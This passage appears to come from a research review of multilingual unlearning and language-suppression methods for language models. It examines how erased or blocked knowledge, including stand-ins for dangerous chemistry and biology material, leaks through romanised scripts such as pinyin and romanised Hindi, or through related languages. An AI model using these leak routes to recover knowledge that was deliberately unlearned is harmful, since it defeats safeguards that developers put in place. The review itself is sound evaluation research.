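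In the Hindi test by Skow and colleagues, suppression depended on the script of the question, although every answer was in Devanagari. This result doesn't fit the table, because a block that only stopped the model from writing the answer would have worked for questions in both scripts, wherever in the model it was.

A block's trigger matters as well as its location. Suppose unlearning changes a late layer so that it lowers the probability of an answer whenever the state contains both "Kalkidan Abera" and "romanised Hindi". The change would be late, as Xiang and colleagues found, but a question in Devanagari wouldn't trigger it. Verma and colleagues found that the units most closely tied to Hindi differ almost completely between the two scripts, so training could easily make the block depend on the script.

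The same distinction may explain one of Xiang and colleagues' results. Unlearning in English cut the Turkish score of a model taught in Turkish by more than half, which is odd if unlearning mostly affects late, language-specific layers. A block in those layers could still lower the Turkish score if the author's identity triggered it, whatever the language of the question.

Latent romanisation concerns only how the model writes its answer, so it can't explain leakage that depends on the question. To test the table, a researcher would have to keep the question in one script and change the script of the answer.

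### Removing what the languages share

Lizzo and Heck tried to directly remove the part of a fact that languages share. They used UNLEARN to find the weight directions tied to the facts in each language separately, excluding directions that unrelated tasks also use. The directions that overlap across languages form a shared subspace, and each language's remaining directions are orthogonal to it.

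A two-number example shows what removing a subspace means. Suppose a fact in Hindi corresponds to the weight change (3, 4), with the first number lying along the shared direction and the second along the Hindi remainder. Removing the shared subspace leaves (0, 4), and removing the remainder leaves (3, 0). In general, if the columns of $B$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted subspace, the part of a vector $w$ that stays is:

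$$w' = w - BB^{\top}w$$

When Lizzo and Heck removed the shared subspace, the model passed their forgetting test in all languages and kept most of its general ability. When they removed the remaining part specific to one language, that language showed strong forgetting and the others barely changed. Lizzo and Heck take this as causal evidence that facts have a language-independent core with smaller language-specific parts.

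Removing either part stopped the model from answering in a given language, which suggests that it needs both. Removing only the remainder is closer to suppression, because the shared part survives and the model can still use it in other languages. Removing the shared part may come closer to erasure, but the remainders stay in the weights, and the forgetting test doesn't show whether a little further training would bring the facts back.

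If Hindi had a separate remainder for each of its two scripts, removing the Devanagari remainder should leave romanised Hindi working. The paper presents these removal experiments in a chart without a table of values, and its text doesn't specify whether "all languages" includes romanised Hindi and pinyin.

In their cross-script tests, Lizzo and Heck also ran UNLEARN jointly on every language and script except one, which they then tested. The table shows forget quality, which must exceed 0.1 to pass.

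| Model | Tested in | Unlearned in the other script only | Unlearned in everything but the tested script | Unlearned in the tested script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Devanagari | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| Llama 4 | romanised Hindi | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.267 |
| Aya-23 | Devanagari | 0.178 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| Aya-23 | romanised Hindi | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Magistral | Chinese characters | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.181 |
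| Magistral | pinyin | 0.092 | 0.180 | 0.219 |

The first of the two conflicting figures for Llama 4 is more plausible. Adding other languages helped in every row and turned both failures into passes, but the underlying gaps shrank by only about 0.01 at most.

### Training only the middle layers

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) argues that unlearning fails to spread between languages because it changes the wrong layers. Its method, MUTE, finds the layers that depend least on language, then trains just one of them and freezes the rest.

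It uses two measures to find these layers. The first, centred kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among a set of questions in two languages. It is high if questions that are close together in Spanish are also close together in Hindi. The second measures how strongly a layer groups text by language. If $S$ is the cosine similarity of two sentences with different meanings, the score at layer $l$ is:

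$$\mathrm{LRDS}_l = \text{average } S \text{ (same language)} - \text{average } S \text{ (different languages)}$$

For example, if unrelated Hindi sentences have an average similarity of 0.62 to one another and 0.60 to unrelated German sentences, the score is 0.02. A score near zero means the language makes little difference to how similar the sentences are.

MUTE keeps the layers with above-average alignment and a language score below a chosen multiple of the lowest such score. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 8 to 23 of 32. The researchers set the multiple for each model after looking at the curves (2.5 for Llama, 4.4 for BLOOM and 1.5 for Qwen), so the selection isn't fully automatic.

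Li and colleagues used secondary-school chemistry questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with history and law as the knowledge to keep. They taught the model all three subjects in seven languages, then applied RMU in English, Spanish and Portuguese only. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layer trained | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, all seven | History and law, German only |
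|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75 | 59 | 58 |
| 2 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 55 | 49 |
| 16 | 0 | 57 | 56 |
| 30 | 74 | 59 | 58 |

Training layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge but badly damaged the model's ability in languages that weren't part of the unlearning, such as German. Training layer 30 removed nothing, even in English. The middle layers gave the best result. For comparison, the researchers trained all layers in the same three languages with gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the unwanted answers. Chemistry also fell to 1%, but history and law fell to 20%.

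The layer-30 result is another reason to be cautious about interpreting late-layer changes in the model's state. Xiang and colleagues saw the largest differences in late layers, but they had trained the whole model, so changing only one late layer might not have been enough.

MUTE did remove knowledge in other scripts. The three languages used for unlearning all use Latin letters, but chemistry accuracy in Devanagari Hindi fell from 64% to 0% after training at layer 9. The Qwen2.5-7B test covered twelve languages, nine of which were not used in the unlearning. Script made little difference in this test. Of those nine languages, the five with non-Latin scripts kept 33–43% of their earlier chemistry accuracy, and the four with Latin script kept 28–43%.

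Overall, though, unlearning was much less effective on Qwen than on Llama. Qwen's average chemistry accuracy fell from 43% to 16%. Training layer 12, which is outside the region MUTE selected, lowered it to about 2%, while average accuracy on history and law was 12% instead of 13%. The middle of the model was again a good place to intervene, but using the two measures didn't identify the best layer.

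The harm from training early layers also depends on the unlearning method. When Li and colleagues used SimNPO instead of RMU, training a shallow layer of Llama left history and law at 55% and chemistry at 0.7%. Training layer 9 was only slightly better, at 59% and 0%.

Li and colleagues call the result "genuine erasure". Their evidence is that the logit lens no longer finds the right answer in the model's intermediate layers. For English chemistry questions, the probability of the right answer was 23% in the original model, 29% after teaching and 1.5% after unlearning at layer 9.

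A model that had lost its knowledge of chemistry should return to roughly 23%, since the source questions have four options and guessing would give about 25%. A probability of 1.5% means that the model now avoids the right answer or can't process the question properly. RMU deliberately scrambles the state, so the lens should find little in it. Every weight outside layer 9 is unchanged, so whatever those weights hold about chemistry is still there. The reversal test that Xiang and colleagues used would be a useful check.

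Li and colleagues did not test any language in two scripts. If romanised pieces appear as late in Llama-3.1 as they do in Llama-2, layer 9 comes well before them, so MUTE should stop answers in both scripts. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of this, because the model may only have to produce an option's letter. The TOFU questions would be better, because their answers are full sentences.

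### Choosing which languages to unlearn in

The obvious remedy is to unlearn a fact in every language the model supports. Skow and colleagues tried this on nine models that had each learned the same facts in six languages. A judge model evaluated the answers to questions about the unlearned facts. They measured retain damage as the average drop in the likelihood of correct answers the model was supposed to keep.

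| Unlearned in | Full leakage | Garbled output | Retain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.553 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Best three languages | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| All six languages | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.130 |

Unlearning in English alone left more than half of the answers fully exposed. Unlearning in all six languages cut that to 14%, but garbled output rose from 3% to 17%. The garbled answers were to questions about the forgotten facts, so they don't show that the model got worse at everything else. Retain damage was almost the same in both cases. The 14% remained exposed even though no language was left out, evidently because unlearning stopped at a 95% loss of the learned advantage.

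The middle row flatters the three-language option. Skow and colleagues tried every set of three and picked the best in hindsight, subject to a limit on retain damage. A developer would have to choose beforehand, which is the purpose of their method, COVER. It compares the model's internal states for ordinary questions and their translations. If an English question has a similarity of 0.80 to its Hindi translation and 0.70 to the closest unrelated Hindi question, the margin is 0.10. Averaging over questions gives a margin $M_{s \to t}$ from source language $s$ to target language $t$. The simplest version of the method then scores a set of source languages $S$ by its coverage of the other languages $T$:

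$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

The score matches each remaining language to its closest source, so adding a second source that covers the same languages gains little. COVER combines this score with five related ones, using weights based on the results of earlier unlearning runs. It doesn't need translations of the facts that the model should forget.

Skow and colleagues tested COVER on new sets of facts in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. It reduced the access left in the other three languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average over all possible sets of three, but 27% to 45% of the original access remained. In a separate test with six languages in five scripts, COVER's share of fully leaked answers was only two to four percentage points lower than with three arbitrary sets of languages.

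One of their results suggests that unlearning in similar languages is inefficient. When unlearning used two languages from the same set, Hindi and Nepali were the worst pair in all three model families, leaving 77% to 93% of the access to the removed knowledge in the other four languages. The best pairs left 50% to 58%. Hindi and Nepali are related and share the Devanagari script, so unlearning in the second may largely repeat the effect of the first. Each figure comes from a single training run.

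None of the three language sets used to develop COVER contains the same language in two scripts. But a developer could enter Devanagari and romanised Hindi separately and measure the margin between them. A small margin would be a warning that unlearning in one script was unlikely to reach the other.

Unlearning in every script of one language takes much less work than unlearning in every language. Hindi needs only one extra copy of the forget set, romanised by software, plus some everyday spellings. Skow and colleagues trained each of their Hindi runs on only one form of the question, so it isn't known how much would leak after unlearning in both. A useful experiment would be to unlearn the same facts in both forms, test spellings the model hadn't seen during unlearning, and then use the reversal test to check whether the facts were gone or only blocked in both forms.

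## Can one language be suppressed while its script stays in use?

Developers sometimes want a model to stop using a whole language. Korean companies that work with Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have found Chinese in the answers. Researchers call it language confusion when a model writes in a language the user didn't expect. Blocking Chinese characters only stops the script, since Chinese can also be written in Latin letters, as pinyin. A model that can't write Chinese in either form may still understand it.

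| Aim | What has to disappear | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a script | Devanagari characters in answers, whatever the language | Count characters |
| Stop writing a language | Hindi answers, whatever the script | Ask for Hindi in both scripts and have a Hindi speaker read the answers |
| Stop understanding a language | The ability to use Hindi input, whatever the script | Ask questions in Hindi and request answers in English |

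A model can meet one of these aims and miss the others. For example, a model with all Devanagari tokens blocked could still answer a Hindi question correctly in English.

If a developer blocked Chinese characters to stop a model from writing Chinese, the model could still write pinyin, such as "ni hao" ("hello"). The block would also remove much of written Japanese, because Unicode uses the same codes for the characters the two languages share.

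Blocking Devanagari would likewise miss romanised Hindi and would also remove Marathi. Blocking only letters typical of Hindi, such as the dotted ज़, doesn't help much, because many people leave out the dot. Without the dot, दरवाजा could be Hindi or Marathi, and only the surrounding words show which.

Suppressing French while allowing Spanish is harder still. Blocking Latin letters would remove both, along with English and most computer code. Blocking "ç" would stop "français" but not "bonjour". The word "animal" is spelled the same in both languages, so a control on French would have to stop "l'animal dort" ("the animal is sleeping") but allow its Spanish equivalent, "el animal duerme".

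### Making Chinese characters less likely

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothie-Qwen*, edited the matrix that turns a model's final internal state into token scores. The method needs no training. It first gives every token a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1. Of the 151,643 tokens in the vocabulary, the 26,153 that contain a character from Unicode's main Chinese block get 1. Ordinary English tokens get 0.

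Another 1,457 tokens are fragments of characters, which may or may not become Chinese when the model joins them to other fragments. The program combines each fragment with a random sample of other tokens. If 12 of 100 combinations produce a Chinese character, the fragment's risk is 0.12. It then multiplies each risky token's row in the matrix by:

$$S = 1 - (1 - m)\,\frac{\log\left(1 + (s - 1)\,r\right)}{\log s}$$

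Here $m$ is the lowest multiplier allowed, and $s$ controls how far the multiplier falls for tokens of medium risk. At the recommended settings, $m = 0.5$ and $s = 10$, a complete Chinese character gets a multiplier of 0.5, and the fragment with a risk of 0.12 gets 0.84.

Multiplying a token's row by a number multiplies its score by the same number. Suppose a Chinese token scores 20 and the best Korean token scores 18, which makes the Chinese token about 7 times as likely as the Korean one. Halving the Chinese token's score to 10 makes the Korean token about 3,000 times as likely as the Chinese one. Halving a negative score would instead raise it, for example from −10 to −5. This rarely matters, because Ji and colleagues report that the Chinese tokens overwhelmingly have positive scores.

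In one test, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B received 1,000 Korean prompts that asked for the Chinese translation of a word, such as "refrigerator". After the edit, its score rose from 0.19 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no Chinese. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction of over 95% in "unintended" Chinese, but the prompts explicitly asked for Chinese. On ordinary Korean exam questions, where any Chinese would be unintended, the score was already at least 0.99 before the edit, and accuracy barely changed afterwards.

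One example from Ji and colleagues shows the leak. When asked in English for the numbers one to three in Chinese, the original model wrote each character with its pinyin in brackets. The edited model wrote only the pinyin, including "yī" and "èr". Ji and colleagues consider this a good outcome because the user still gets the information, but it is a failure for a developer who wants to stop the model from writing Chinese. They did not count pinyin across the 1,000 answers, so its frequency is unknown. The original model had also written the pinyin, so the example doesn't show that blocking characters makes a model use pinyin more.

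The edit shouldn't affect how well the model understands Chinese, because it changes only the last step of the computation. An exception would be a model that uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. Another reported drawback is that the edit is permanent, so it also interferes with legitimate requests for a Chinese translation. Japanese probably suffers too, though it wasn't tested.

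### Does Qwen insert pinyin into Korean answers?

In *LLM Decoding Control Method for Blocking Foreign Language Generation*, Lee and Lee report that Qwen3-32B mixes both Chinese characters and pinyin into Korean answers. Their 30 Korean prompts were about such things as Chinese expressions, the meaning of Chinese words and the languages of China. A good answer to a question like that might well quote some Chinese and explain how to pronounce it. The result therefore confirms that both forms appear, but it doesn't show that Qwen adds pinyin to Korean answers on topics unrelated to Chinese.

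Lee and Lee's method bans any token that contains a character from certain Unicode ranges by setting the token's score to minus infinity at every step. The ranges cover Chinese characters, Japanese, Cyrillic, Thai and pronunciation symbols, a group in which they include pinyin, phonetic symbols and combining accents.

With five answers per prompt, the rate of foreign text fell from 23.4% to 4.9%, and the average number of foreign tokens per answer fell from 3.8 to 0.3. Runs of foreign tokens fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. This fits Lee and Lee's argument that a first Chinese token makes further ones more likely, so blocking the first prevents the rest. Lee and Lee don't explain why any foreign text remained. Fragments of characters may have got through, because a fragment on its own doesn't decode to a character in a banned range.

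The filter can catch pinyin only if it has tone marks. "Nǐ hǎo" contains "ǐ" and "ǎ", which a Unicode range can cover, while "ni hao" consists of ordinary Latin letters. If Lee and Lee used the same ranges to count foreign text, their results would also leave out plain pinyin. They give no separate figure for pinyin.

Adding common pinyin syllables to the banned list would not solve the problem. "Ma" and "shi" are Chinese syllables, but they also begin "market" and "ship". A token in Latin letters often doesn't belong to a single language, so a filter would have to check several words together.

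### Blocking a script only when it doesn't fit

A permanent ban also removes foreign words that belong in an answer, such as "Python" or "iPhone" in a Korean text. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict at each step which scripts suit the next token. It uses the model's final internal state and can block tokens before the model picks one, without changing the model's weights.

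The gate divides the vocabulary into four families: Chinese and Japanese characters, Latin letters, symbols, and everything else. The paper calls the last family "low-resource", although it includes Devanagari, Arabic, Cyrillic, Korean and Thai.

The method relies on the fact that the model usually has a suitable token available. When Qwen3-8B was about to go wrong, a token in the right language was among its top three candidates 99% of the time. It often lost to a Chinese or English token partly because of the length of the tokens' vectors. If $h$ is the internal state and $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$, the score is:

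$$z_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos(h, e_i)$$

A long vector gives a token a high score even if it points in a less suitable direction. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of the Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the 5% of tokens with the longest vectors, compared with 0.14% of the low-resource ones. Suppose a Chinese token has a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.3, while a Hebrew token has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.4. The Chinese token wins by 0.45 to 0.40, but dividing by the lengths puts the Hebrew token ahead by 0.4 to 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

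Zhang and colleagues used the corrected scores to produce training examples for the gate. A family counted as suitable if any of its tokens was among the top candidates after the correction. They trained the gate to predict which families were suitable, using about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages.

The gate never blocks symbols or the low-resource family, and it always allows the family of the most recent non-symbol token. It doesn't intervene if none of the model's likely candidates belong to an allowed family. According to a poster on the method by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, it changes only 0.33% to 0.38% of tokens.

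The main test was translation from English into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only items whose reference translation contains no Latin letters. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one character from the wrong script.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese, before | After | Latin, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
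| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Translation quality stayed the same or improved slightly. The abstract describes the reduction as "often by an order of magnitude", which fits the Qwen models best. For Latin letters, only Qwen3-30B improved tenfold, while Gemma improved twofold and Llama about threefold.

The gate also removed some legitimate English. In a test where 38% of the reference translations contained Latin letters, it reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with any Latin letters from 46% to 26%. The gate allowed 87% of the English insertions that human annotators had judged natural.

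Zhang and colleagues designed the gate to prevent accidental mixing, and it would be a poor way to suppress a chosen language. It never blocks Devanagari, so it can't stop Hindi or Marathi. French and Spanish both use the Latin script, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can't separate languages that share a script. Pinyin also counts as Latin, so the gate would let it through wherever it allows English. In a Hebrew answer where Latin letters don't belong, the gate might block pinyin, but only by blocking all other Latin text too. The tests counted characters and did not measure pinyin separately.

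### When a character count misses the wrong language

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) raises the scores of tokens in the target language instead of lowering those in the unwanted one. It adds a constant to the score of every token whose characters all belong to the target language's script, which leaves the odds between any two boosted tokens unchanged. The multiplication in Smoothie-Qwen changes the odds between the tokens it affects. For example, if two Chinese tokens score 20 and 18, halving both scores cuts the odds between them from about 7 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

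Their results for French show that a character count can fail badly. They prompted Llama 3 8B in French to summarise French news articles, without specifying the output language. Judged by characters, only 0.24% of the tokens were in the wrong language, but FastText, a language identifier, classified 47% of the lines as not French. English summaries would explain the difference, since English text contains almost no characters that French doesn't use.

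An instruction to write in French left 0.39% of lines wrong, and boosting characters only cut this to 0.35%. In Hindi, an instruction left 8.59% of lines wrong, and boosting cut this to 0.74%. Boosting therefore helped far more in Hindi, which isn't written in Latin script. Ukarapol and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well for languages that overlap with Latin script. It would also boost Marathi as much as Hindi, which shares its script. They don't report how much of the wrong text in the Hindi test was romanised Hindi.

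### Removing a language's features

Controls inside the model could in principle separate languages that share letters, because the model's internal state depends on context as well as characters. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, where they replaced the noun at the end of Spanish sentences with a French or Korean one. The feature most closely tied to Spanish was more active on the foreign noun than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. Both changes were larger for French than for Korean.

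The researchers then removed the top two features for a language, one layer at a time. They subtracted the part of the internal state that lay along each feature's direction, then let the model continue. They measured the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token. A rise of 0.7 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens has roughly halved.

Removing a language's features raised the loss mainly in that language, by amounts that varied widely between layers. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and in some layers removing French features noticeably impaired the model's Spanish. It had almost no effect on Japanese. In some layers, removing both French features together raised the French loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing features one at a time could underestimate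 their combined effect.

A higher loss doesn't show which of the three aims the method achieves. To predict the next word of a French text, a model has to understand the preceding words and be able to write French. The loss could rise because either ability got worse. Testing translation from French into English and from English into French would help separate them. The loss also doesn't show whether the model would refuse to write French, switch to another language or write worse French.

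Deng and colleagues worked with ten languages in their usual scripts and did not test romanised text. Their features respond to more than individual tokens, so one of them might also work for pinyin. But Verma and colleagues found that the features selected for Hindi's two scripts were almost entirely different.

Another of Deng and colleagues' methods changes the language of a text by adding a steering vector only when the original language's features are active. In most cases, this switched the language more reliably and did less damage to other languages than adding a vector everywhere. But if a Hindi feature is active only on Devanagari, romanised Hindi would never trigger the switch.

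### Training against a language vector

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, suppressed languages as a side effect of removing other knowledge. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget dangerous material about biology and hacking. Their method, which is related to RMU, pushed the internal states for such texts in a direction connected to a language instead of a random direction.

To find the direction for French, they gave the model the beginnings of English texts and asked it to finish them, either with no mention of a language or with an instruction to answer in French. A simple classifier learned to tell the two sets of internal states apart, and its weights supplied the direction $v$. For each text to be forgotten, the training then moved the internal state $x$ towards:

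$$x' = x - c\,(x \cdot v)\,v$$

With $c = 1$, this removes whatever part of the state lies along $v$. Dang and colleagues call the method ablation, but they used $c = 68$ for languages, which pushes the state far in the opposite direction. If the part along $v$ was originally 0.1, the target is 0.1 − 6.8 = −6.7.

The table shows the share of answers in which a language identifier, Lingua, found the requested language. The last column gives the share for the original model with no instruction about language.

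| Requested language | Original model | After training | Original model, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Vietnamese | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The requested language almost disappeared from the answers, apart from a background level of French and Spanish. Lingua found each of these in 22% of answers even when nobody had asked for them, perhaps because it misread some English words. After training, the model answered nearly every request for another language at least partly in English. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, which test general knowledge, also fell from 58.4% to between 50.0% and 53.0%.

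The method may have suppressed the instruction to change language more than French itself. The classifier compared English texts with and without a request for French, so its direction could represent "follow the request to change language". Dang and colleagues don't report whether the model trained against French could still write Spanish on request. If it couldn't, the effect wouldn't be specific to French. They tested a random direction as a control only on prompts that didn't request another language, so this control doesn't establish whether a strong push in any direction would have had the same effect.

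All the texts in this test were in English, so the results don't show whether the model still understood French. They also don't cover romanised Japanese. Since the training worked against the request for Japanese, it might also stop a model from following a request for Japanese in Latin letters. A prompt written in Japanese without such a request might avoid this effect. Both are guesses, but easy to test.

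### Disabling the neurons for Hindi

Verma and colleagues intervened on groups of neurons that they had already linked to particular languages. They compared neurons selected only for Hindi in Devanagari with neurons selected for both Devanagari and romanised Hindi. While the model processed Hindi, they replaced one group's values in all layers at once with averages from English text.

A second experiment set the values of the neurons from the word-shuffling test to zero. Some of these neurons had been selected for both ordinary and shuffled text, and others only for ordinary text. The table shows the perplexity for Hindi after the intervention divided by the perplexity before it, so 1 means no change and 2 means that perplexity doubled.

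| Neurons selected for | Intervention | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari only | English averages | 0.31 | 7.74 |
| Devanagari and romanised text | English averages | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary and shuffled text | Set to zero | 2.79 | 4.35 |
| Ordinary text only | Set to zero | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Random groups of the same size changed the perplexity by less than 6%. The Devanagari-only neurons clearly matter, but their effects went in opposite directions in the two models. Verma and colleagues found that the smaller model's output had often abandoned Hindi and continued in fluent English, with an occasional switch to another language such as Bengali. Its ratio of 0.31 therefore doesn't show that it had become much better at Hindi, as such a ratio normally would.

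The paper attributes the low perplexity to English being more probable under the model. This explanation works if perplexity was measured on text the model wrote. If it was measured on fixed Hindi sentences, a model that had switched to English should have had higher perplexity, as the larger one did. The paper doesn't make clear which text was used, so the examples of switching are better evidence than the ratio.

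The neurons shared with romanised text had only small effects, but they may still be important. Replacing a neuron's value with its English average changes little if the neuron behaves similarly in both languages, however much the model relies on it. There were probably also fewer shared neurons than Devanagari-only ones. The overlap of about 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model means roughly one shared neuron for every four Devanagari-only ones, if the Devanagari and romanised sets are the same size.

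These results seem to contradict the abstract, which states that generation depends most on units "invariant to surface-form perturbations". That is true of the neurons that remained in the selection when the words were shuffled, but not of those that remained when the script changed, which had effects of only 5% or 6%. The paper treats both changes as "surface form", but shuffled Hindi is still in Devanagari and has mostly the same tokens. Many of the neurons that remained after shuffling may therefore be tied to Devanagari, and some could be the same ones as in the table's first row. The two experiments also used different interventions, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

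After Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons that had passed the shuffling test, the smaller model wrote किरायedarों instead of किरायेदारों ("tenants"). The middle of the Hindi word is in Latin letters, much like the romanised pieces that the logit lens shows in intermediate layers. Interfering with these neurons may have let a romanised piece through to the output. But the same intervention also produced कriminal, an English word that begins with a Devanagari "k", so the mixing may be a sign of general damage. Verma and colleagues did not count how often the Latin letters spelled Hindi.

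The interventions used text in its usual script and didn't test romanised Hindi or Marathi. Disabling the Devanagari-only group would probably leave much of the model's ability in romanised Hindi intact, and it might damage Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari.

### Separating the language from the script

None of these methods compares Hindi with another language while keeping the script constant. A researcher could do this with translations of the same sentences into Hindi and Marathi, each written in Devanagari (D) and in Latin letters (L). With $\bar{h}$ as the average internal state for each version, a possible direction for Hindi would be:

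$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{Hindi, D}} + \bar{h}_{\text{Hindi, L}}}{2} - \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{Marathi, D}} + \bar{h}_{\text{Marathi, L}}}{2}$$

Both sides have the same meaning and the same mix of scripts, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the language. This assumes that language and script contribute separately to the internal state. If the model instead has distinct representations for "Hindi in Devanagari" and "Hindi in Latin letters", as Verma and colleagues' results suggest it partly does, the average would mix the two. The researcher would then need a separate direction for each script and would have to check each one against Marathi in the same script.

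The table lists the likely failures of the existing methods. Apart from the two marked as observed, they are inferences that nobody has tested.

| Method | What it targets | Was the romanised form measured? | Likely leak or damage | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling down Chinese tokens | Chinese characters | One example, no count | Pinyin remains (observed once); Japanese gets worse | Count pinyin in the answers; ask for Japanese |
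| Banning characters | Several scripts and accented letters | Not separately | Pinyin without tone marks remains | Have a Chinese speaker read the answers |
| Language Confusion Gate | Scripts that don't fit the context | Not separately | Hindi appears in Marathi answers, or French in Spanish ones | Identify the language of whole sentences |
| Boosting a script | Tokens outside the desired script | Not separately | Another language with the same script gets through | Ask for Marathi and check for Hindi |
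| Removing sparse features | Features most active for one language | No | Related languages get worse (observed for Spanish); romanised text is unaffected | Measure the loss in both scripts and in related languages |
| Training against a language vector | Probably the request to use a language | No | Prompts written in the language still work; requests for other languages fail | Prompt in Japanese without an instruction; request Spanish after suppressing French |
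| Disabling Devanagari-only neurons | Hindi in Devanagari | No | Romanised Hindi survives; Marathi gets worse | Translate to and from Hindi and Marathi in both scripts |
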